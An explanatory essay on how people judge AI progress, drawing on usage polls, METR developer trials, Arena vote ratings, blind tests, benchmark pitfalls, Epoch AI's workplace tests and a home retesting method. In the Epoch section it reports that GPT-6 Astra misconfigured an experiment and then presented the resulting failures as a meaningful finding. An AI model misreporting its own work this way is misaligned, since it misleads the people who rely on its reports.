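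If a chatbot invented half of its references in 2023, it was sensible to stop asking for references, but it is a mistake to treat that as a fact about AI in 2026. The mistake can waste many hours. Suppose retrying a task takes 15 minutes, and a model that could do it would save half an hour a week over the next six months. The saving comes to 13 hours, so the attempt is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 2 per cent. Many people don't try again because nothing prompts them to, as ChatGPT looks much the same after a new model arrives.

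Retesting helps only if the person gives the model a fair trial. If a new model succeeds at a task half the time, half of the people who try it once will think nothing has changed. If they each try three times, only one in eight will see it fail every time. A sceptic may stop after a first failure and take it as confirmation, or dismiss a success as luck. Some doubt after one success is reasonable, since weak models also sometimes succeed, but repeated successes should change the person's mind.

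Low expectations can also reduce what a person gains from a better model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides their time between projects done with AI. If the worker underestimates the AI, they put too much effort into each project, and their output grows more slowly than it could as the AI improves. The result is theoretical, but an accountant who still recalculates every figure would be an example. Overestimating the AI can be worse, because the worker checks too little and a more capable model can then lower their total output.

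The participants who had read an understated description did raise their opinions within one session, so expectations are not completely fixed. Researchers could survey people about which model they last used, when, and for what, to find out whether failure to retest or fixed expectations is the more common problem. If it is failure to retest, people who have recently tried a current model on demanding work should judge it fairly accurately. If it is fixed expectations, these people should still underestimate the model, and should rate it higher when they don't know which model they are using.

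GPT-5's launch could have produced both mistakes. Someone who tried it only on 7 August, while the switching software was broken, would still be judging it by a fault that OpenAI said it had fixed the next day. Another person might have returned a week later, found it somewhat better than o3, and called it a failure because it was not the leap Altman had led them to expect.

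## Whether occasional users underestimate and frequent users judge better

Testing the claim directly would mean asking people what current models can do, recording how often they use AI, and comparing their answers with the models' test results. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Several polls measure how often people use AI, how highly they rate it or how they feel about it, but they don't check whether the ratings are correct. The evidence on frequent users' mistakes is better, though most of it is about software developers.

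### How often people use AI

When Ipsos polled US adults for Epoch AI in March 2026, about half had used an AI service in the past week. Of these users, 34 per cent had done so on only one day, 49 per cent on two to five days, and 16 per cent on six or seven. Even on their busiest day, 62 per cent had used AI for only one or two quick tasks.

Most later figures show rapid growth. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reported that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (SSRS, 2026) reported that weekly chatbot use grew from 52 to 65 per cent in the three months to May. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that the share using AI "almost every day" fell from 22 to 16 per cent between late winter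 and early summer, although the survey interviewed mostly the same people both times. Their two answers about how often they used AI had a correlation of only 0.66, which means many of them moved between categories within four months.

The October poll in the Epoch AI series can't be used to extend Edelman's figures, because the top answer is now "5 or more days". This moves someone who uses AI from Monday to Friday from the middle group in March to the top group in October. Epoch AI also changed "past week" to "past 7 days", and its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that such changes may affect the answers. Epoch plans to ask the same core questions every month from now on.

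The number of frequent users depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked people about their habits, while Ipsos asked them to count days in one particular week:

| Poll | Date | Who counts as a frequent user | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Interacts with AI at least once a day | 51% |
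| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Uses a chatbot at least once a day | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% |
| YouGov | April 2026 | Uses AI tools daily or more often | 21% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Used an AI service on 6 or 7 days of the past week | 8% |

The same person could therefore count as a frequent user in one poll and an occasional user in another. Any finding that frequent users think differently about AI depends on how the pollster defined frequent use.

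Frequent use doesn't mean experience with agents either. Only 9 per cent of the AI users in the Ipsos poll had ever used a system that completed tasks by itself. Even if everyone in that 9 per cent used AI nearly every day, about two fifths or more of near-daily users had never tried an agent. When Pew Research Center asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and fewer than 0.5 per cent named agents. Shumer and Karpathy were impressed mainly by agents, so in early 2026 a large share of daily users had no more direct experience of that improvement than occasional users did.

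### What people think AI can do

The closest evidence on the claim comes from a YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens in July 2026. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports how they compared AI with humans on three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

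On all three, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans than people who rarely or never used it. The article gives no figures for the two groups, and it combines rare users with people who have never tried AI.

This fits the claim that occasional users underestimate AI, but higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model can do 60 per cent of the tasks on a list, and occasional users guess 45 per cent while frequent users guess 80. The frequent users are further from the truth. On factual questions, the 18 per cent who rated AI below humans were probably wrong, since a current model can answer questions on far more subjects than most people can. For creativity, there is no agreed answer to compare the ratings with.

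The answers also reflect what people think of the humans in the comparison. In the same poll, 52 per cent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 37 per cent said it was better than Barack Obama, with large differences between the parties. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and generally rated it higher, so politics could account for some of the difference between heavy and light users. Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI was better at thinking than the average computer programmer, but that question doesn't measure what they believe about AI's ability to write software.

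Many users already have a high opinion of AI. In an Elon University survey, 49 per cent of language model users thought the models were smarter than themselves, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*.

Comparing the public with specialists could help if the questions had checkable answers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed 76 people who work in the field and 212 members of the public on whether AI can be creative, make art, think and be conscious. No benchmark can settle these questions, so even a large disagreement wouldn't show which group was right. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* used a more practical format, comparing AI with professionals task by task. It found that 44 per cent expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software a decade from now, and 32 per cent expected it to be better at diagnosing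 medical conditions. The same format would suit a survey of what people believe AI can do today, with answers split by how often they use it and checked against results such as the automation rate.

Polls give some evidence that the public notices AI progress. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51 per cent of US adults surveyed in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent said about as fast and 8 per cent said not as fast. The results aren't split by how often people use AI, but they limit how many occasional users could find progress slower than expected. Ipsos found that about 42 per cent of adults that month had used AI in the past week but not nearly every day. Even if everyone who chose "not as fast" belonged to this group, they would make up only about a fifth of it.

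People can be surprised by the pace and still underestimate what AI can do. Someone who expected chatbots to remain a novelty may be surprised that they now write decent letters and not know that an AI agent can build an app. People may also judge the pace by how many of their colleagues have started using AI.

### Liking, trust and worry

Frequent users are more optimistic about AI in general, but not about everything. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided people into non-users, light users (once, twice or a few times in the past month) and heavy users (many times or almost every day), and asked about AI's effects over the next ten years. The figures are from June and July 2026, except those on medical research, which are from February and March.

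| Expected effect | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the US overall | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |

If heavy users simply liked AI more, they should also be less worried about jobs, but the three groups gave almost the same answer. But the answers don't distinguish beliefs about capability from values. One person may expect job losses because they think AI is very capable, and another because they expect employers to replace people with AI that does the work worse.

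Part of the difference on medical research comes from people who had no opinion. Among non-users, 23 per cent weren't sure, compared with 5 per cent of heavy users. Even among those who had an opinion, heavy users were more likely to expect a positive effect (76 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of non-users).

Trust is also a poor measure of what people think AI can do, because a person can believe that a model is right nine times out of ten and still refuse to rely on it for the dose of a medicine. Quinnipiac University found that 51 per cent of adults had used AI to research a topic, but only 21 per cent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very excited about it than those who said they knew hardly anything (12 per cent against 3), but they were also more likely to be very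 concerned (50 per cent against 31).

People who avoid chatbots often have reasons that better models wouldn't address. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of non-users cited a lack of interest as a major reason, 54 per cent cited concern about their personal information, and 45 per cent cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Some of those who distrust the accuracy may be judging chatbots by models that no longer exist, but Pew didn't ask when they had last tried one.

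### METR's developer trials

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that experienced users can misjudge what AI does for them. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

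Specialists who had not done the tasks were further off. Economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent, according to the study's abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. Even then, METR (2025) worried that people would take it to mean that AI wasn't capable or useful. METR's other research had recently shown that models could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. A capable model can still slow down an expert who knows the code well and has to write instructions, wait for the model and check its work.

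The developers' mistake about their own speed may be more lasting, but they could still judge a new release correctly. The trial compared working with AI to working without it. A developer who always overestimates the benefit by the same proportion will still correctly notice that one model helps more than another. They would misjudge the jump only if the error changed, for example if excitement about a launch made them overestimate the new model more than the old one. The trial also had no group of occasional users, who might have made the same mistake or a larger one.

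In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, and *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticised posts that presented the first estimate as proof of an 18 per cent boost.

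The trial had a more serious problem than wide intervals. Some developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they wanted its help with. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant explained that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have saved him more time.

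These choices probably hid some of the benefit. METR thought that the true speed-up could be much larger among the missing developers and tasks, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The returning developers' results changed from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster. If the two trials are treated as independent, a change that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the developers and tasks differed between the trials, so the comparison can't show how large the improvement was.

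A developer's refusal to work without AI is not good evidence of how much it helps either, because developers in METR's first trial wrongly thought AI was helping them. Still, frequent users don't praise every new model. Karpathy had doubts about coding agents until December 2025. METR's second trial was also more favorable to AI than its first, but it can't show whether the improvement came suddenly in December or gradually over the year.

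### Complaints that a model has become worse

Frequent users also report sudden declines in a model's quality. They often suspect that the company has secretly weakened the model to save money while keeping its name. Some of these complaints turned out to have a real cause.

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic confirmed in September that three infrastructure faults had degraded some of the answers. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, and at its worst it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code during that period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand, but admitted that its own evaluations had missed the problems users reported. The users had noticed a real decline,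 even if some of them wrongly suspected that it was deliberate.

OpenAI likewise confirmed that a fault had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its launch day. These cases are a reason to investigate complaints, but they don't show that other complaints are correct, because chance alone produces many bad days. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and a person gives it 20 tasks a day. They will usually see about two failures, but about one day in 23 they will see five or more. Among a million such users, about 43,000 would have a day that bad on any given day, enough to fill a forum with reports that the model had suddenly become worse.

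Users may also get a different model without noticing. In the Ipsos poll, 18 per cent of AI users said that a service switched them to a less capable or slower version at least once a month, and another 25 per cent weren't sure whether this happened. A user who has been switched may correctly notice that the answers got worse but wrongly conclude that the company changed the model they started with.

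### Daily users who see a plateau

Some people who use AI every day see hardly any progress. *The AI perception gap* describes an experienced engineer who had tried several models and ways of working, and who thought the leading models were about as good as a year earlier. He said the models could write some code but couldn't do his job. This is a second-hand account of one person, so it can't show how common the view is, but it is a counterexample to the idea that anyone who uses AI daily will notice the jumps.

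The author's explanation is that many engineers still ask AI for pieces of code and paste them into their work, while the most productive ones let an agent write, run and correct a whole program. If this is right, how someone uses AI matters more than how often they use it.

A frequent user can also miss the improvement by giving each new model harder work. A developer who gives one-hour tasks to a model with a one-hour time horizon will see half of them fail. If they give four-hour tasks to a later model with a four-hour horizon, half will fail again. Someone who judges the models by their failure rate would conclude that nothing had changed, although each success now saves four times as much work.

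The opposing argument is that frequent users get used to improvements, because each new model soon becomes the standard for judging the next. Someone who returns after a year sees several steps at once. A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a person's idea of normal moves towards the current model's ability by a fraction k of the remaining gap each month, and ability grows by g points a month. The gap that a daily user perceives then settles at:

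gap = g / k

On Epoch's index, the frontier gains 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. If a daily user's standard moves halfway to the current model's level each month (k = 0.5), the model will never seem more than about 2.3 points better than what they are used to. Someone who stopped using AI for a year and kept their old standard would notice all 14 points at once, a jump six times as large.

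The value of k in this example is invented, and the result depends on it. At k = 0.1, the daily user's gap would eventually grow to almost 12 points, and the two people would have nearly the same impression. Finding out how quickly people get used to a better model would take an experiment. The reception of GPT-5 fits the argument, but inflated expectations and launch-day faults make it a poor test of habituation.

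The returning user also has to remember what the old model could do, get access to a current one, and try a task that the old model did badly. Many occasional users won't do all three.

### Enthusiasts choose to use AI more

Frequent users might think more highly of AI because they have seen more of it, or they might use it more because they already thought highly of it. A poll taken at one point in time can't show which is true.

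The second effect can be large by itself. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 30 are impressed. If 60 per cent of the impressed people become frequent users but only 10 per cent of the others do, 18 of the 25 frequent users will be impressed, compared with 12 of the 75 occasional users. That is 72 per cent of frequent users and 16 per cent of occasional users, although nobody learned anything from using the chatbot more.

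Use and opinion probably influence each other, since people who find a better use for AI also use it more. YouGov's result therefore shows only that people who use AI less tend to rate it lower. They may be underrating it, or they may have tried it on the things they need, judged the results correctly and found little reason to continue. The evidence that frequent users judge better is no stronger. METR's first trial shows that they can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, and Morabito and colleagues found no measurable difference between frequent and infrequent users in how far false descriptions swayed them.

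Researchers could interview the same people repeatedly about specific tasks to check whether their estimates of what AI can do become more accurate after they start using it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has answers from 1,241 people at two points in 2026, including how often they used AI, but it asked what effect they expected AI to have, not what they thought it could do. Random assignment would be better than repeated interviews, because people may start using AI more after changing their minds about it. Researchers could pay some occasional users to use a frontier model every day for a month, leave the others to their usual habits, and then ask both groups to predict which of a set of new tasks the model would complete.

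## How informal testing compares with systematic evaluation

Without such a study, people have to judge a new release by less direct evidence. They can try the model on launch day, rerun old prompts, look up a ranking based on other users' votes, or read benchmark scores. These methods often disagree. When Improvado, a marketing software company, compared Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, the two tied on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 ranked first among agents on Arena, which is based on users' votes, though the error margins overlapped. Improvado also gave both models the same four everyday tasks. It recommended Fable for writing and long documents, and Astra for maths and for operating a computer.

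### First-day impressions

Testers often call an informal first look at a model a "vibe check". They give the model whatever real work they have at hand and compare the result with what they remember of older models. They also notice things that most benchmarks don't score, such as tone, speed and response length. For example, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Mowshowitz's review, Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1, a difference a regular user could notice within minutes.

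The main weakness of informal testing is that testers rarely give the old model the same task on the same day. They also know which model they are using, and may stop once they see something impressive. In her launch review of Astra, Parrott warned that "a beautiful first result isn't always a finished product".

Reading many first-day impressions isn't a reliable way to judge a model, because people mostly post the striking ones. Suppose 100 early testers each try one very ambitious task, and the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time. About five of them will have an astonishing result to post, and a reader who sees only those posts will greatly overestimate the model. Similarly, a reader who sees only posts about silly mistakes will underestimate it.

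### Repeating the same prompts

Some testers keep a set of prompts and run them on every new model. Willison is known for asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Using the same prompts each time makes the comparison fairer, and a prompt that nobody has published can't have ended up in a model's training data. The pelican prompt is now so well known that it no longer has that second advantage.

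The settings have to stay the same too. When Willison ran his prompt on one model at two levels of reasoning, the medium level produced a round white bird pedalling along a beach, and the highest produced a bird crouched low over the handlebars, with speed lines. Someone who used the medium level for an old model and the highest for a new one could mistake the effect of the setting for progress between releases.

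The reasoning setting can also determine whether a model succeeds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which an agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material using a simulator that may be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning setting. Someone who never changes the defaults would therefore see a larger step from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 than someone who always uses the maximum.

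Small sets of prompts also produce clear winners by chance. Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4* compared the models on seven prompts. The reviewer knew which model had written each answer and picked a winner for each prompt. If two models are equally good and every prompt has a winner, one of them will win at least five of the seven prompts about 45 per cent of the time.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

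Arena, formerly called LMArena, collects far more comparisons than any one person could. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers from unnamed models. They vote for one of them or call it a tie, and only then see the names. Arena uses a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI and METR use, but it compares two models rather than a model with a task. Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that few visitors have compared directly, as long as both have faced some of the same opponents.

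If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or 0.75, and 1 / 1.75 is 0.57. Other leads convert in the same way:

| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences matter, since adding 100 points to every model would change none of these percentages.

About 380 votes between two models are enough to detect a 50-point lead reliably, but one person would find it hard to notice. If a newer model has that lead over an older one, a careful user who compares ten pairs of answers has a 56 per cent chance of preferring the newer model more often and a 22 per cent chance of an even split. In the remaining 22 per cent of cases, the user will prefer the older model more often and wrongly conclude that it is better.

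### Easy prompts, length and style

The size of a model's lead on Arena depends on what visitors ask. Suppose a new model wins 75 per cent of votes on hard prompts but only half on easy ones, where both models do well. If one prompt in five is hard, the new model wins 55 per cent of all votes, a lead of 35 rating points. If every prompt is hard, it leads by 191 points. Arena publishes a separate ranking for hard prompts, which is a better place to look for improvements that are difficult to see on everyday questions.

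Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time, a model that always writes more gains 35 points without being more capable. Arena can correct for this by adding the differences in length and formatting to its formula and estimating how much they sway voters. But the correction can go too far, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as covering an exception the shorter one left out.

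Votes also can't reveal errors that voters miss. If neither answer to a legal question looks wrong, voters may choose the one that sounds more confident. Since a vote records only which answer someone preferred, a 64 per cent share could mean that the new model is slightly better at most things or much better at a few.

### Blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the X user @flowersslop built a website for comparing it with GPT-4o. In each of several rounds, visitors voted for one of two answers to the same prompt. They then learned which model they had preferred. By the week after its launch, the tool had more than 213,000 views, according to VentureBeat, and the results people shared were split, with only a slight majority favoring one model. First AI Movers reported that many technical users preferred GPT-5, while a large share of everyday users still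 chose GPT-4o for its warmer, more creative answers.

This test covered only part of the difference between the two models. The creator used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers, which left out what was probably its largest advantage on hard questions. Both models also had instructions to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". That made the test blind but removed differences people would notice in ordinary use. The results came only from people who chose to share them. Even if GPT-5 had been 50 points ahead, many of them would have preferred GPT-4o.

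Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, designed a more detailed comparison of the same two models. Evaluators held their own conversations with both, and the labels "Model A" and "Model B" changed at random between conversations. They rated 13 aspects of each model's personality, such as tone and emotional intelligence, and explained each rating. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones, which a single vote cannot do.

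Blind tests can also show large changes over several generations of models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the images became more realistic, and it doesn't depend on what people had heard about the models. But the test can now barely detect further improvement, and a newer generator could be much better at following instructions without changing the result.

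### What hiding the names fixes

Hiding a model's name prevents its reputation from influencing the judge. Morabito and colleagues found experimentally that a false description of a model changes people's opinion of it, and they warned that the preference data behind public leaderboards may measure expectations at least as much as capability. But their participants thought they knew which model they were using, while Arena's visitors don't know until they have voted, so the warning applies better to reviews and star ratings than to Arena.

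Blind judges can still distort a comparison by asking questions that are too easy, missing factual errors, favouring long answers or stopping after three prompts. They may also recognise a model by its habits, especially if they use it every day, so frequent users are harder to blind than occasional ones.

### Where benchmarks overstate a step

Benchmarks use fixed tasks and written scoring rules, so they avoid most of these problems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores are highly correlated, even across fields, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. The correlation may reflect a general ability, or companies may just work on every field before each release. In either case, a higher score doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement for users.

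Most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval from realistic job tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The same model completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

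The type of task matters just as much for time horizons. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. With a 100-fold gap, a model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would have a three-minute horizon on visual computer use. Both horizons were growing at about the same rate, so a user who wanted help with websites got similar relative gains from a much lower starting point.

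Scores can also mislead because of contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. A model can then score well partly from memory. Developers may also tune models for particular tests, which is known as "benchmaxxing". Testing models on new material is one check. Epoch AI had models play the strategy game Slay the Spire, which came out almost ten years ago and is widely discussed online. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of games at the lowest difficulty and 17 per cent at the highest. It won 35 per cent at the highest difficulty of the sequel, released in 2026. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied on memorised advice should have done badly at the sequel.

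Epoch AI has other evidence that improvement isn't just memorisation. Newer models do better at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which companies are unlikely to have trained them on. Still, benchmarks can have other faults. In October 2026, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that runs the model. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that Astra scored nearly perfectly with a custom adapter on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, explained that the adapter kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and raised its score to 99.9 per cent. MindStudio thought the test could be fair if ChatGPT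 or Codex normally works the same way. But OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with those of older models run under less favourable conditions, so part of the apparent jump came from the adapter.

Smaller differences in settings can also change scores. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent. It attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings, which organisations often don't publish. That ten-point gap is larger than many of the differences between releases.

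Automatic scoring can also exaggerate the jump between releases. This happened with the Remote Labor Index, where the automated judge accepted more than twice as much of the newest models' work as people did.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to combine the realism of informal testing with written standards. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his job, trying to get AI to do them. All three attempts failed:

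- Claude Code copied an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- Claude's browser extension could not copy an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

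Ho gave AI a 10 per cent chance of managing the website by the end of the year, 10 per cent for publishing the article, and 5 per cent for writing it. He wanted output he would use himself. The website looked good, and only a comparison with the original revealed the wrong numbers, so a quick look would have given a much better impression.

For the October test, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

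Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 per cent, meaning they met about two thirds of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones. For example, models were good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Astra's pilot experiment shows why a person still had to check the work. Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader unfamiliar with the set-up could have believed. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one.

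The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and did worse when they had to pick up a style from examples or interpret results. Models with publicly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined work.

AI had fully caught up on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. This keeps the test difficult but makes progress harder to see. If Epoch removes every task models learn to do, AI will always fall short on the remaining tasks, however much it improves.

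Epoch published another round of tests on 17 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong tested that model, Claude Fable 5.2 and four others on real Epoch work, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's own capability index. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was a record and, according to Epoch AI, above the trend that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

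Fable 5.2 had also more than doubled its predecessor's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The results are compatible because the tests measure success differently. A model that succeeds on two projects in five scores 40 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch asked whether it could rely on the model, and a manager still has to check the work if it is acceptable only two times in five. A pass-or-fail standard also hides any improvement below the pass mark, so Fable 5.2 may have been better than Fable 5.1 at Epoch's work despite the November verdict.

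Eleven tasks from one research organisation, with one attempt at each, can't represent office work in general. Other employers may care less about chart style, or have work that is easier to specify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in two case studies, where paper authors graded agents' attempts at open-ended research. These studies are slow and expensive, but they could give other professions an answer that GDPval couldn't.

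### When users noticed first

Informal testers have sometimes found problems that systematic evaluation missed. In the best-documented case, users reported a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 that Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect.

GPT-5's launch is a similar case. Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users said the change had broken their workflows, and others suspected that the new system for automatically choosing models was picking the wrong one. That system had in fact broken down, but a benchmark that sent its questions directly to GPT-5 would have bypassed the fault and shown a normal score.

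Users have an advantage over evaluators in that they test the whole product, including the servers, the app and the software that selects the model. Evaluators usually test one model in a fixed set-up, often before release. When many users complain at once, evaluators therefore have good reason to rerun the evaluation on the product itself.

Companies usually publish benchmark results on the day of release, which makes it harder for users to notice an improvement first. But users can notice improvements that don't show up in a headline score. GPT-6 Astra's combined score was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Jozefiak noticed an improvement in computer use that OpenAI's more detailed results partly confirmed.

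### A test for occasional users

An occasional user can avoid the worst errors of a first-day impression with some preparation:

1. **Save tasks.** When the AI fails at something, keep the exact prompt and any files. Collect about 20 tasks, including a few that it did well, because a new release can also be worse at some things.
2. **Write down what counts as a pass.** For a household budget, this might be that the total matches the bank statement and no payment is missing. Do this before seeing any new answers.
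3. **Run each task three times on the current model and keep the answers.** The old model may disappear from the app when the new one arrives. Start a new chat each time, turn off memory, and note the model, the plan and the reasoning setting.
4. **Do the same with the new model.** Use the same plan and settings. Comparing last year's free model with this year's paid one measures the effect of the subscription as well as the release.
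5. **Hide the names.** Paste the answers into plain text files, and ask someone else to shuffle them and number them.
6. **Score every answer before looking up which model wrote it.** Count a task as passed if at least two of the three answers pass.

Rerunning the old model matters because the saved tasks are mostly its failures. If a model succeeds half the time on a kind of task and the user saves only the failures, the same model will succeed on about half of them when it tries again. Without a rerun, a new model that is no better would seem to have fixed half of the old one's mistakes.

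The full test produces 120 answers, which take four hours to score at two minutes each. Running it once a year therefore makes more sense than running it after every release. A year's progress is also easier to detect than the change from one release to the next. People who want a quicker test can do fewer runs, but chance will then affect the results more.

### What 20 tasks can show

Tasks that both models pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one of them passes. The last column shows how often two equally good models would produce a result at least this one-sided, in either direction:

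| Passed only by the new model | Passed only by the old model | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 22% |
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |

A result of six to none is therefore fairly good evidence of a real improvement on this kind of work, but three to none is not. Twenty tasks are about enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, but far too few to detect a rise from 90 to 95 per cent. In the second case, the new model would pass more tasks than the old one only about 61 per cent of the time, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

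Repeating each of 20 tasks three times shows whether a success was luck, but it provides less information than testing 60 different tasks. Repeated runs of one model on one task usually end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. A user who wants to learn about other kinds of work needs to test other tasks.

The success rate will also be uncertain. If the new model passes 12 of 20 tasks, its true rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Even a model that fails one task in seven would pass all 20 about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 correct answers about medicines don't make it safe to stop checking the dose.
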